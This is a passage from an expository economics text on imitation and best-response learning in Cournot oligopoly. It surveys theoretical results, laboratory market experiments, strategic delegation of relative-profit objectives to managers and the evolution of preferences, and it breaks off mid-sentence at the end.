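Schipper tested whether firms would abandon copying as a poor strategy once a competitor calculated its output properly. The test mixed imitators with best-responders, firms that choose the most profitable output given what their rivals produced in the last period. An imitator needs to know only its rivals' outputs and profits, while a best-responder also needs to know demand and its own costs.

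A market of only best-responders settles at the Cournot output as long as they do not all adjust at once. If four firms each start at 24.75 and always adjust together, each cuts its output to 12.375, then raises it to 30.94, then cuts it to 3.09. *Imitation Dynamics in Cournot Games with Heterogenous Players* credits Theocharis (1960) with the finding that such a market is stable only with fewer than three firms. Inertia solves this by letting firms adjust one at a time.

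In a market with both imitators and best-responders, the process can settle wherever the imitators all produce the same output, that output is at least as large as the best-responders', and the best-responders have adapted to it. The table shows what happens if the imitators each produce 24.75.

| Imitators | Best-responders | Output of each best-responder | Profit of each imitator | Profit of each best-responder |
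|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 19.8 | – | 392.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 18.6 | 459.4 | 344.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 16.5 | 408.4 | 272.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 12.4 | 306.3 | 153.1 |
| 4 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Imitators earn more than best-responders in every market that contains both. The best-responders react to the imitators' high output by cutting their own, which keeps the price up. The imitators gain more from this because they sell more. Schipper compares the imitators to the leading firm in Stackelberg's model, which chooses a large output and leaves its rivals to adapt, although the imitators get this advantage without planning it.

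If all the firms produce the Cournot output, imitators and best-responders earn the same profit. But a single imitator mistakenly producing more can be enough to end this equality, because the other imitators copy it and the best-responders cut their output. Schipper proves that imitators therefore earn strictly more than best-responders on average in the long run. He presents his paper as a failed attempt to prove Friedman's claim that firms that do not maximize profits disappear.

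The table also shows that each additional imitator lowers the profits of all the others, and that when only imitators are left, they earn no profit.

In Thijssen's model, each firm chooses its most profitable output given a belief about how its rivals will respond, and occasionally adopts the belief of the most profitable firm. A firm that believes it cannot affect total output produces more than firms with other beliefs. When the price is above cost, it also earns more than they do, so its mistaken belief spreads. This is the only belief that Possajennikov found could be stable.

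Thijssen shows that the Walrasian outcome is then approximately the only stochastically stable one if firms change their beliefs so rarely that outputs have time to settle between changes. In his simulations of three-firm markets over 150 periods, beliefs changed fairly often. The Walrasian output was the most common and became more so towards the end, but the Cournot and collusive outputs also appeared often.

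### How far a clever opponent can get ahead

Best-responders assume that their rivals will repeat their last action. An opponent that knew the imitator's rule and planned ahead might do better. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper studied this in two-player games where one player copies the other whenever the other has earned more. *Imitation Dynamics in Cournot Games with Heterogenous Players* summarizes their finding that imitation is unbeatable unless the opponent can use the imitator as a "money pump".

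In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can keep beating an imitator forever. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper. The imitator then copies paper, so the opponent plays scissors, and so on.

A Cournot market with two firms has no such cycle. As shown earlier, while the price is positive, the opponent's lead equals 99 × output − output² for the opponent minus the same expression for the imitator. That expression is highest at an output of 49.5.

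Suppose the imitator starts at the two-firm Cournot output of 33. The opponent can earn more than the imitator only by choosing an output closer to 49.5, the competitive output per firm. The imitator then copies that output, so the opponent must move closer still to get ahead again. Each profit lead equals the reduction in squared distance from 49.5, so the leads add up to at most (49.5 − 33)², or 272.25.

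The opponent's total profit can therefore never exceed the imitator's by more than 272.25, a quarter of what each firm earns in one period at the Cournot output, however long the game lasts and however clever the opponent is. If the opponent takes this lead and then wants to make money, it has to earn less than the imitator. Its best reply to an imitator that produces 49.5 is to produce 24.75, which earns it 612.6 per period while the imitator earns 1,225.1.

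### When firms can change their rules

Firms might switch to imitation if imitators out-earn best-responders in the same market. Schipper conjectured that imitators would eventually take over if firms reconsidered their decision rules much less often than their outputs. Ding and colleagues tested this with a model and found that a market of best-responders producing the Cournot output can also survive in the long run.

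Each firm in their model has an output and a rule, which is either imitation or best response. From time to time, a firm may reconsider its rule. It judges each firm's rule by that firm's average profit since the firm last revised its rule, up to some maximum number of periods. It can adopt only rules that some firm already uses, and it has some chance of adopting the rule of any firm with the highest average. Firms occasionally make mistakes in choosing their outputs. They also make mistakes in choosing their rules, but no more often.

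Without mistakes, the firms always end up using the same rule and producing the same output. This is the Cournot output if they are all best-responders, but it can be any output if they are all imitators.

Suppose all four firms are imitators and have earned nothing at the Walrasian output for nine periods. One of them switches to best response by mistake and cuts its output to 12.375. It earns 153.1, while each imitator earns 306.3. Imitators earn more in this period, as Schipper's result predicts. But each imitator has averaged only 30.6 over all ten periods, so best response appears to be the better rule. If the others adopt it, all four move to the Cournot output and earn 392.0 each.

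Schipper's conjecture fails because his result compares imitation and best response in a market that contains both. Firms that look back further also count the time when everyone imitated and earned nothing, which can make best response look better even while the best-responder earns less than the imitators.

This advantage disappears if no firm reconsiders its rule for ten periods after the switch, because the average for imitation then rises to 161.2 and overtakes that of best response. But best response can also spread in a way that does not depend on past profits. If the firm changes its rule but inertia keeps its output at 24.75, all four firms still earn nothing, so the two rules are tied and the other firms may adopt best response.

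Imitation can return in a similar way. If one of four best-responders becomes an imitator by mistake, it copies the Cournot output that everyone is producing and still earns the same profit as the others, so they may adopt its rule too. One firm mistakenly producing 24.75 is then enough to bring back the Walrasian output.

One mistaken change of rule is enough to move from either outcome to the other, so both are stochastically stable. This disproves the conjecture that only imitators can survive, but it does not show that the two outcomes are equally common, because stochastic stability depends only on the number of mistakes, not on how likely the other steps are. If firms rarely reconsider their rules, for example, they may seldom do so during the short time when best response has the higher average.

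Ding and colleagues prove that these are the only two stable outcomes when mistakes about rules are rarer than mistakes about outputs. Imitators at any other common output soon leave it, because a single mistake in output is enough to move them away. When both kinds of mistake are equally common, imitators can spend a positive share of their time at many outputs besides the Walrasian one. By their formula, these outputs range from 33 to 66 units per firm with two firms. With four firms and small enough steps between outputs, they range from zero to 99.

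The collusive output lies within the four-firm range. To get there from the Walrasian output, the firms first switch to best-responding, which brings each firm's output to 19.8, and then switch to imitation. One firm produces 35 by mistake, and the others copy it, so each loses 35. If one then produces 12.375 by mistake, it loses the least, so the others copy it and each earns 612.6.

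## What laboratory markets show

Huck and colleagues used a four-firm market to test whether people copy the most profitable seller, as Vega-Redondo assumed, or choose a best reply to what their rivals last produced. People need information about each rival to copy, and knowledge of demand and costs to choose a best reply. The experimenters varied both kinds of information, so that in some markets people could follow only one rule.

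The 120 participants, all students at Humboldt University in Berlin, played in fixed groups of four for 40 periods, with six groups in each of five treatments. To create inertia, each seller had only a two-thirds chance of being allowed to change output in each period after the first. The experimenters paid participants according to their own profit, plus a fixed sum per period that covered any possible loss. Participants earned about 25 marks on average, whereas sellers who always produced the Cournot output would have earned about 43 each.

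### What sellers knew and what they produced

The table gives average output per seller in the last 20 periods. The Cournot output is 19.8 and the Walrasian output 24.75.

| What sellers knew about the market | What they saw of their rivals | Output per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Demand and costs | Total output | 20.6 |
| Demand and costs | Each rival's output and profit | 22.9 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 23.4 |
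| A few general facts | Each rival's output and profit | 24.1 |
| Nothing | Each rival's output and profit | 34.7 |

Sellers produced more when they could see each rival's output and profit, whether or not they knew the market. They produced less when they knew more about demand and costs. Huck and colleagues compared five pairs of treatments, counting each group as one observation, and all five differences were statistically significant.

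Sellers in the first two rows had a calculator that showed their most profitable output for any total their rivals might produce, so anyone who used it did not need to know what each rival had earned. Yet if every seller produced the average output in the first row, where sellers did not see this information, each would earn about 339 per period, compared with about 169 at the average in the second row, where they did.

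The sellers in the last row lost money in almost every period. At their average output the price is zero, so the seller with the largest output loses the most. Anyone who copied the most successful rival, or who wanted to outdo the others, would have cut output. Huck and colleagues suspected that these sellers did not understand the situation, so they added the treatment in the fourth row. There they told sellers that they all faced the same conditions, that these would not change, and that the price fell as total output rose. Average output in that treatment was close to the Walrasian level.

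That average leaves out one group, in which a seller produced 99 or 100 units in 18 of the last 20 periods and two others responded by producing nothing. At an output of 100 the price is zero, so this seller lost 100 while those two lost nothing. Huck and colleagues report that including the group does not change their main results.

Few people followed either rule exactly. Among sellers with all the information, 16 of 24 moved at least part of the way towards their best reply, and 6 of 24 moved towards the output of the most profitable seller. Eleven moved towards their rivals' average output, which neither theory predicts. Huck and colleagues conclude that a minority of pure imitators may explain the higher output in the second row. Forty periods are too few to test Vega-Redondo's long-run theorem.

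No group managed to collude. The price rose above the collusive level of 50.5 in only 12 of the 1,200 periods across the 30 markets. Some sellers cut their output to about 12 to invite cooperation, but gave up when their rivals took advantage. One seller who knew the market had more success by periodically raising her output to 100, waiting for the others to cut back, and then earning almost a monopoly profit.

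### When sellers set prices

Many economists would have expected sellers to collude if they could see one another's results. George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels break down because members can cut prices in secret, so information about individual firms should help cartels survive. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly*, contrasted this argument with Vega-Redondo's. They compared the first two treatments in the table with new markets in which four sellers of differentiated products set prices.

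In the new markets, the Nash equilibrium price is 39.25 and the collusive price is 151. The price is 31.8 if sellers copy the most profitable rival or maximize relative profit. Over the last 20 periods, the average price was 45.2 when sellers saw only their rivals' average price, and 41.3 when they also saw each rival's price and profit. This difference is about half the gap between the Nash price and the price under copying, but it was not statistically significant, and six groups per treatment are too few to distinguish a modest effect from none.

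Neither kind of market supported Stigler's argument, but some evidence from outside the laboratory does. Huck and colleagues cite a study by Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard of the Danish concrete industry, where the competition authority published individual firms' prices to make the market more transparent. Prices rose by 15 to 20 per cent, and the authority stopped publishing them. The concrete makers may have had more opportunity to learn to cooperate than students have in 40 periods.

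### Why other experiments disagree

Fouraker and Siegel had already found in 1963 that groups of three sellers produced more when they had complete information. But Huck and colleagues point out that Fouraker and Siegel reported only the choices from the second-to-last period of each session, so the results do not show how people learned.

Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and belief learning in an oligopoly experiment*, tested three rules of behaviour that lead to the competitive, the collusive and the Cournot outcome. The rule that leads to collusion is to follow the firm whose output would earn the industry the most if every firm produced it. Bigoni (2008), in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly*, describes their design. Groups of three sellers who knew demand and costs played for 100 periods. Some groups saw only total output, others saw each rival's output, and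 the rest also saw each rival's profit.

Sellers who saw only total output settled only at the Cournot outcome. Markets often reached the Walrasian outcome when sellers could see profits, but not otherwise. This agrees with the Berlin results. But markets in which sellers could see individual outputs, with or without profits, also settled at the collusive outcome, which never happened in Berlin. Offerman and colleagues' markets had one fewer seller than the Berlin markets and ran two and a half times as long, and later experiments suggest that both differences help collusion.

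Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003) were more sceptical about copying. Their markets had two or three sellers and lasted only 22 periods. In the easiest version, people had a convenient profit table and saw their rivals' outputs but not their profits. In the two harder versions, they had a minute to decide and much less usable information about the market, but the screen highlighted the output that had earned the most. Average output rose with difficulty but stayed well below the Walrasian level, and if anything people copied the most successful seller less often as difficulty rose.

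The harder versions changed several things at once. In Berlin, sellers who knew less about the market produced more, even when they could not see their rivals, so higher output under difficult conditions is not evidence of copying. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend's direct measure of copying is therefore more informative than their averages, and it counts against the idea that people copy because they cannot work out anything better.

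Rassenti and colleagues (2000) found no effect from showing five sellers one another's outputs over 75 periods. But the sellers had different costs and did not know each other's. According to Huck and colleagues, the least efficient seller's unit cost was nine times that of the most efficient. Copying a rival's output makes little sense then, so the experiment provides little evidence about markets of similar firms.

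### What sellers choose to look at

Bigoni let people decide what information to use. Forty-eight students in Bologna played in groups of four for 40 periods, in a market with a Cournot output of 16 and a Walrasian output of 20. The screen always showed what each seller had earned in the previous period. Students had to open a window to see a rival's output, the rivals' total output, their own past results or a profit calculator, and they could have only one window open at a time. They had 30 seconds to decide, and the software recorded how long they looked at each window.

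Average output was 17.8, and the most common choice was the Walrasian 20. People spent the most time on the calculator, but its share of their time fell from 37 per cent in the first half to 32 per cent in the second, while the share spent on individual rivals' outputs rose from 24 to 31 per cent.

Bigoni also checked how well each rule predicted people's choices. In the table, a prediction counts as accurate if the actual change in output was between half and one and a half times the change the rule predicted.

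| What the seller looked at longest | Copying the most profitable seller was accurate | Best reply was accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rivals' outputs, mainly the top earner's | 37% | 19% |
| Individual rivals' outputs, mainly the others' | 24% | 23% |
| The calculator, after checking rivals' total output | 18% | 38% |
| All decisions | 21% | 28% |

People who studied the top earner therefore tended to copy, and people who used the calculator tended to choose a best reply. But they chose what to look at, so the information may not have caused the behaviour. Someone who had already decided to copy would look up the top earner's output. The Berlin experiment is better evidence of cause because the experimenters controlled what each seller saw.

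Bigoni and Fort (2013), in *Information and Learning in Oligopoly*, use the same market and a more detailed statistical model of learning. They too find that best reply is the main influence and that copying pulls output above the best-reply level. People also favoured outputs that had earned them high profits, and this influence was at least as strong as copying.

### What happens over 1,200 periods

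The experiments so far lasted between 22 and 100 periods. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) ran markets of two and three sellers for 1,200 periods by shortening each period to four seconds. Their 72 participants, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, did not know how profit depended on output. After each period a chart showed what every seller had produced and earned, and participants clicked to choose their next output. They met new rivals after every 400 periods.

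*From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with two and four sellers. It used the same demand and cost as the Berlin market and kept the same people together throughout. The table shows median output per seller for Friedman and colleagues and mean output per seller for Oechssler and colleagues. The two experiments used different demand curves, so each column should be compared with its own benchmarks.

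| Output per seller | Friedman and colleagues, two sellers | Friedman and colleagues, three sellers | Oechssler and colleagues, two sellers | Oechssler and colleagues, four sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 | 37.2 | 29.1 |
| Periods 1–400 | 3.17 | 3.11 | 34.8 | 25.6 |
| Periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 | 29.5 | 22.8 |
| Periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| Collusive | 0.10 | 0.10 | 24.75 | 12.375 |
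| Cournot | 3.00 | 2.67 | 33 | 19.8 |
| Walrasian | 6.00 | 4.00 | 49.5 | 24.75 |

In the first 50 periods, all four kinds of market were more competitive than Cournot, as in most earlier experiments. With two sellers, output later fell well below the Cournot level and, in Santa Cruz, almost to the collusive minimum. With three sellers, output also ended up below the Cournot level, though only one group colluded perfectly.

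Friedman and colleagues trace the change to the rule people followed. In the first 50 periods of the three-seller markets, people moved about two thirds of the way towards the highest output in the market and ignored the average. In the last 50, they ignored the highest output and moved a little over half of the way towards their rivals' average. They also tended to keep going in the same direction if their last change had raised their profit. When all the sellers match one another in this way, they cut output together, all earn more, and so cut it again. If one seller then expands, the others soon expand too.

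This experiment also suggests that experience matters more than time to think. Fifty periods took a little over three minutes in Santa Cruz and more than an hour in earlier experiments, but subjects behaved much the same in both.

Four sellers did not learn to collude. Their average output fell for about 600 periods, then levelled off at about 22, still above the Cournot level. Each earned an average of 222 in the last 400 periods, compared with 392 in the Cournot equilibrium. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that four sellers are too many for collusion even over a long period.

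Markets with the same number of sellers behaved very differently. Three of the six two-seller markets sustained the collusive output and the other three settled near Cournot, so hardly any were close to the average of 29.3. Of the six four-seller markets, three stayed near the Walrasian output. The others reached the Cournot level at times, and one came close to collusion around period 800 but did not stay there. With only six markets of each size, one or two behaving differently could have changed the averages considerably. The contrast between two and four sellers is clear, but these markets give only a rough idea of how often groups of either size collude.

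### Copying rivals or wanting to beat them

Copying the most profitable seller and maximizing relative profit both lead to the Walrasian output, so high output alone cannot show which one sellers are doing. Huck and colleagues paid sellers only for their own profit. Anyone who gave up profit to get ahead of a rival therefore did so either by mistake or because they cared about winning.

Their first two treatments help to separate these explanations. Sellers who knew the market and saw only their rivals' total output could still work out their rivals' average profit and compare it with their own. A stable desire to beat the average should therefore have raised output in this treatment too, but output was only slightly above Cournot. It rose further when sellers saw each rival separately, as one would expect if they copied individuals. It is still possible that seeing a particular rival earn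 more makes people competitive in a way that an average does not.

An experiment on unequal fixed costs by Apesteguia and colleagues provides a second test. Forty-five people in London played in groups of three for 60 periods, choosing among 40 numbered actions without knowing how these affected their earnings. The Cournot output was 30 and the Walrasian output 40. In eight of the 15 groups, one member received a bonus of 50 points every period without the others knowing.

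This bonus raised profits by more than a third in the simulations of mechanical copying. A fixed bonus doesn't change the best output for someone who wants to maximize their lead. Average output was 34.7 with the bonus and 34.1 without it, and profits were about 40 per cent below the Cournot level in both cases.

This result counts against mechanical copying but is only weak evidence that people wanted to win. They did not know how their choices affected anyone's payoff, so they could not have calculated the output that maximized their lead. They may have noticed that one player earned more than the others for similar actions and taken this into account.

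One might try to measure rivalry by calculating the weight λ that would produce the output each seller chose. With linear demand, λ = n + 1 − (a − c)/output, where output is that of one seller, n is the number of sellers, a is the highest price buyers would pay, and c is the unit cost.

| Market | Output per seller | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| Huck and colleagues, market known, only rivals' total seen | 20.6 | 0.20 |
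| Huck and colleagues, market known, each rival seen | 22.9 | 0.68 |
| Huck and colleagues, nothing known or seen | 23.4 | 0.77 |
| Bigoni | 17.8 | 0.50 |
| Apesteguia and colleagues, no bonus | 34.1 | 0.48 |
| Oechssler and colleagues, four sellers, periods 801–1,200 | 22.2 | 0.55 |
| Oechssler and colleagues, two sellers, periods 801–1,200 | 29.3 | −0.38 |

The sellers in the third row knew nothing about the market and saw nothing of their rivals, so they could neither copy them nor know whether they were ahead. Yet their λ is higher than that of sellers who could see every rival's profit, so λ does not measure a motive. People who do not know the market may produce too much because they start too high and adjust slowly.

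A quiz that Friedman and colleagues gave at the end of some sessions provides more direct evidence of a mistake. It described a market in which the rivals produced the Cournot output and asked which of two outputs would earn more. A correct answer paid 50 cents. All 24 people who had to choose between the Cournot and Walrasian outputs wrongly picked the Walrasian one. With two sellers, producing 6 units against a rival's 3 earns 30 and leaves the rival with 20, whereas producing 3 earns both of them 40. People had confused earning more than a rival with earning more than they otherwise would. A wish to win does not explain the error, since the 50 cents gave even the most competitive person a reason to answer correctly.

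In the long experiments, some pairs of sellers learned to collude. The two sellers in such a pair cannot both have been pure relative maximizers, because neither would then have gained from colluding. They could still have been moderately rivalrous, since two sellers with a λ of 0.5 would gain from cutting output together.

Some participants may well have enjoyed beating their rivals. In Kimbrough and Reiss's experiment on spite, where people had no successful rival to copy, many did as much harm as the rules allowed. In a market, a few such people could have a large effect if others copied their high output without sharing their motive. To separate this motive from copying, an experimenter could pay some sellers according to their profit and others according to how far their profit exceeds their rivals', and show both groups the same information. If copying alone caused the high output,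 the two groups would behave alike.

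## When an owner gains by giving an agent a relative objective

An owner who cares only about profit can sometimes earn more by hiring a manager who wants to beat the competition. Suppose that one owner in the four-firm market gives its manager a relative weight of λ = 1, while the other three managers maximize their own firms' profits. If the other managers know this, they expect the firm to produce a lot, so they produce less themselves. In equilibrium, the firm produces 33 units and each rival produces 16.5, and the owner's profit rises from 392.0 to 544.5.

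If the rivals do not know, they continue to produce 19.8 each. The manager then produces 29.7, and the owner's profit falls to 294.0. The manager has still done well by the relative objective, because the rivals earn only 196.0 each.

| Objectives in the four-firm market | Output of the first firm | Output of each rival | Profit of the first firm | Profit of each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have λ = 0 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 392.0 | 392.0 |
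| First has λ = 1, rivals know | 33 | 16.5 | 544.5 | 272.3 |
| First has λ = 1, rivals do not know | 29.7 | 19.8 | 294.0 | 196.0 |
| First has λ = 3, rivals know | 49.5 | 12.4 | 612.6 | 153.1 |
| All have λ = 0.66 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 178 | 178 |
| All have λ = 1 | 24.75 | 24.75 | 0 | 0 |

The owner gains only because the rivals cut their output. If the firm produced 33 units while its rivals stayed at 19.8, its profit would fall to 217.8. The rivals' cuts total 9.9 units, which raises the margin on each of the firm's 33 units by 9.9 and its profit by 326.7. A relative objective therefore pays the owner only if rivals can observe it and respond by producing less.

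Announcing the objective may not be enough to make rivals cut back. Once they have cut back to 16.5, the owner could earn 612.6 by secretly telling the manager to produce 24.75 instead of 33. Rivals who suspect this have less reason to cut back, so the owner needs an objective that is hard to change. Miller and Pazgal (2002), in *Relative Performance as a Strategic Commitment Mechanism*, suggest that an owner can commit to such an objective by hiring a manager whose competitive personality is well known.

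An owner can gain even if rivals are not certain to learn the objective. Suppose that all three rivals learn it with some probability, and that the manager knows whether they have. Choosing λ = 1 then pays if the probability is above 39 per cent, while λ = 0.1 pays if it is above about 4 per cent, because a small λ costs the owner very little when rivals are unaware of it.

If all three rivals are sure to know the agent's objective, the best weight for a lone owner is λ = 3, which subtracts the rivals' total profit rather than their average. The firm then produces as much as the leader in Stackelberg's model. With a single rival, the total and the average are the same, so the best weight is λ = 1.

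### When every owner does the same

If all four owners choose λ = 1, the price falls to cost and nobody earns anything. They would not stay there, because an owner that went back to a profit-maximizing manager would earn 50. By Miller and Pazgal's formula, owners who choose their managers simultaneously settle at a λ of about 0.66, which leaves them in a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 178, less than half the ordinary Cournot profit, but an owner that returned to λ = 0 alone would earn only 135.

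John Vickers analysed this kind of delegation in 1985. Two later papers studied managers whose pay depends on a mixture of profit and sales revenue. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) shows that owners reward sales when firms choose quantities. A manager with a sales bonus acts as if each unit costs less to make than it does, and so produces more. *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (Sklivas, 1987) likewise finds that delegation moves quantity competition towards the competitive outcome.

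With constant and equal unit costs, sales contracts make n firms produce as much in total as n² ordinary Cournot firms, so four firms charge the price that sixteen would otherwise charge. In the four-firm market, each firm produces 23.3 units and earns 136. To get this output, the owners would have to penalize profit, because a unit costs only 1 to make and ignoring costs would barely change a manager's output.

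Owners lose less with relative-profit contracts, under which each earns 178, because these contracts make managers less willing to cut output when rivals expand. When rivals add a unit of output, an ordinary manager cuts output by 0.5 units, and so does one with a sales bonus. A manager with λ = 0.66 cuts only 0.39 units, because the forgone sales would also have reduced the rivals' profits. The other owners therefore gain less from an aggressive manager.

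Delegation matters less in markets with many firms. Sales contracts raise output by 18 per cent with four firms, 9 per cent with ten and 1 per cent with a hundred. Fershtman and Judd prove that managers' incentives approach pure profit maximization as the number of firms grows.

Owners could also avoid the trap by telling managers exactly how much to produce. If three owners order their managers to produce 19.8 whatever happens, the fourth gains nothing from an aggressive manager, because the other three will not cut their output in response. Fershtman and Judd argue that such orders are unattractive when owners do not know future demand. An owner then wants a manager who can adjust output to the market, but such a manager will also cut output when a rival is aggressive.

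An owner can gain even when all owners delegate. Miller and Pazgal give an example with two firms whose unit costs rise with output, ten times as steeply at one firm as at the other. The low-cost owner chooses a weight of 0.71 and the high-cost owner chooses 0.04. Compared with ordinary Cournot competition, the low-cost firm's profit rises by 0.4 per cent and the high-cost firm's falls by 16 per cent. Production also shifts to the low-cost firm.

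Timing can matter even when costs are equal. If one of two firms can hire its agent first, it may take the leader's position. In a two-firm version of the running market, the first owner chooses λ = 1, and the second does best by hiring an ordinary profit maximizer. The first firm earns 1,225.1 and the second 612.6, whereas each would have earned 1,089 without delegation.

These models usually assume that owners alone set managers' contracts. Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, let managers bargain over them. Depending on the managers' bargaining power and how different the products are, both firms may then keep to profit maximization, which removes the prisoner's dilemma.

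### Why price competition calls for a softer agent

The best instruction changes when firms compete on price. If one firm raises its price, some of its customers move to its rival, which can then raise its own price. This makes prices strategic complements, so an owner gains by making its manager less aggressive.

In the earlier market with two differentiated products and b = 0.5, each firm has a markup of 33 and earns 1,452 when both managers choose prices to maximize their own firm's profit. If one owner instead hires a manager with λ = −1/3, who counts a third of the rival's profit as a gain, this manager raises the markup to 36, and the rival responds by raising its own to 33.75. The owner's profit rises to 1,458, but the owner now earns less than the rival, whose profit rises to 1,518.75.

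A manager with λ = 1/3 would instead lower the owner's profit to 1,427, though this would still exceed the rival's 1,390.

If both owners choose their managers' weights, they choose λ = −1/3 when managers set prices and λ = 0.2 when managers set quantities:

| Two firms, b = 0.5 | λ | Output per firm | Markup | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit, choosing quantities | 0 | 39.6 | 39.6 | 1,568 |
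| Delegation, choosing quantities | 0.2 | 41.25 | 37.1 | 1,531 |
| Delegation, choosing prices | −0.33 | 41.25 | 37.1 | 1,531 |
| Own profit, choosing prices | 0 | 44 | 33 | 1,452 |

The two middle rows have the same output and profit. Miller and Pazgal's *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (2001) proves that this holds generally for two firms with linear demand and constant unit costs, including when one firm chooses its price and the other its quantity. Each owner in effect chooses the most profitable point on the line describing how the rival's manager will react. By adjusting the weight, the rival's owner can produce the same line whether its manager sets price or quantity.

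Kopel and Lambertini (2012) show that the softer equilibrium in prices does not always exist in this model, because firms may have an incentive to undercut each other, much as members of a price cartel do.

Fershtman and Judd also find that owners penalize sales when managers set prices. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to other decisions, such as advertising: if a firm's advertising leads its rivals to advertise less, its owner should give the manager an extra incentive to advertise. The right incentive depends on how rivals respond, and an owner who mistakes strategic complements for strategic substitutes will choose a manager who is too aggressive.

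### What executive pay shows

Owners may reward relative performance for a reason unrelated to influencing rivals. A recession lowers the profits of every firm in an industry, however well its managers work. Subtracting the rivals' average profit removes some of this luck from a manager's pay. So a contract with a positive λ is not by itself evidence that an owner wants to make rivals yield.

This argument about luck suggests that relative pay should be common. Aggarwal and Samwick (1999), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, explain why owners may avoid it. For an owner who wants to soften competition, the best contract rewards the manager for rivals' performance as well as the firm's own. The weight on rivals' performance, relative to the firm's own, should be larger in more competitive industries. In data on American executives, Aggarwal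 and Samwick find that pay does rise with rivals' performance, and that it rises more in more competitive industries. In a 1996 version of the paper, they also reported a weaker link between pay and the firm's own performance in those industries.

These patterns fit the theory of price competition, but they could have other explanations. When an industry does well, its firms may have to pay more to keep their executives, so pay would rise with rivals' profits even if no owner was thinking about competition. Large investors often own shares in several competing firms, which gives them less reason to reward one firm for taking profit from another.

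In a doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago, Bloomfield used a change in disclosure rules to test whether owners use pay to influence rivals. After the new rules forced American public companies to publish detailed information about executive pay, large firms in industries that resemble Cournot competition adopted pay based on revenue, as the theory predicts. Smaller firms and firms that compete on price did not. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between pay and rivals' profits, because the rules made contracts visible and the firms that responded were those for which visibility should matter most. However, it does not show that owners also reward managers for beating rivals' profits.

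Strategic Finance's *The effect of relative performance evaluations* reports that firms compete more aggressively when the peer groups used in relative pay overlap more. It also warns regulators that disclosure rules written for investors can change how companies compete. In the four-firm market, making contracts visible could lead owners to raise λ from 0 to 0.66. Buyers would benefit from the lower price, but the investors the rule was meant to help would earn less.

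### When evolution chooses the preference

Evolution can take the owner's place in this argument. It may shape what individuals want, and they then choose how to act based on those wants. Those whose choices earn more leave more descendants or attract more imitators, whatever they were trying to achieve. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this "indirect evolutionary approach" in 1992. It differs from Schaffer's analysis, in which selection acts directly on actions.

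Suppose that firms from a very large population meet in random groups of four and nearly all maximize profit. A rare firm with λ = 1 earns 544.5 if its rivals recognize its preference and 294.0 if they do not. The average profit-maximizing firm earns 392.0 because it hardly ever meets such a firm. The preference can therefore spread only if rivals recognize it and yield. If the four firms were the whole population, the preference could spread without being recognized, because the firm with λ = 1 would earn 294.0 and the others 196.0 each.

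Gaining from a rival's response is different from gaining because the rival suffers. In Konrad and Morath's model of war, for example, the division is fixed before a state decides, so a state that is more willing to fight can get ahead only by hurting its rival.

When rivals recognize preferences, working out which preferences evolve is the same problem as working out which objectives competing owners choose. A weight of 0.66 is stable in the four-firm market because a rare firm with another weight cannot earn more against three rivals with a weight of 0.66. Helmut Bester and Güth found in 1998 that evolution can favour altruism when actions are strategic complements, but selfishness when they are substitutes. Their model did not allow players to be spiteful. Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov separately extended it in 2000 and found that spite can be stable when actions are substitutes.

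Levent Koçkesen, Efe Ok and Rajiv Sethi showed in 2000 that people who care about their relative standing as well as their own payoff can earn more than purely selfish people in the same group. They proved this for broad classes of games, some with strategic substitutes and some with complements. But a player can earn more than the others and still be worse off for having this preference. In the price-setting example, a firm with λ = 1/3 earns more than its selfish rival but less than it would if both were selfish, so its preference would not spread in a large population of pairs.

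Mistaken beliefs can affect rivals just as unusual preferences can. In Possajennikov's model of beliefs about total output, described earlier, only correct beliefs can be stable in a very large population with random groups. Suppose producing q units in the four-firm market costs an extra q²/2. A firm with the stable belief expects total output to rise by 0.30 units for each unit it adds, because its rivals will cut back by 0.70.

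Each firm then produces 18.7 units and earns 280. If all the firms believed that their rivals would not respond, each would produce 16.5 and earn 408. Selection therefore makes the firms' beliefs accurate but leaves them all with lower earnings. If unit costs rise less steeply, the correct belief moves closer to zero and output closer to the competitive level. A large population can thus reach nearly competitive output without any selection on relative payoff.

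### Hidden preferences and meeting one's own kind

These results depend on players recognizing one another's preferences or beliefs. Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2001 that if preferences are hidden, stable behaviour in a large, randomly matched population must be a Nash equilibrium in the payoffs that determine success. Opponents do not yield to a preference they cannot observe, so it affects its owner's success only through the owner's own choice of actions.

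People's reputation or past behaviour may reveal their preferences, but people who are not aggressive also have a reason to appear so. If anyone can imitate the signs of a competitive temperament without lowering their own payoff, opponents will stop responding to those signs. The advantage of having such a temperament is more plausible when people deal with each other often enough to learn each other's preferences and those preferences change slowly.

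Visible preferences do not always favour spite. In 2007 Eddie Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya let paired players have any preferences, not just different values of λ, and found that when players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient for the pair. Suppose two firms in the running market have settled at the symmetric delegation outcome, where each has λ = 1/3 and earns 919. A new type of firm could behave like the existing firms when it meets one of them, but restrict output when it meets its own type. Two of the new firms would earn 1,225 each, so their type could spread. Spite survives in the simpler models partly because they exclude such flexible preferences.

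Even when preferences are hidden, a cooperative preference can gain an advantage if people tend to meet others of their own kind, which economists call assortative matching. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied this in 2013. Suppose that a rare type produces x units and almost everyone else produces y. If the rare type meets its own kind with probability σ, its average payoff is

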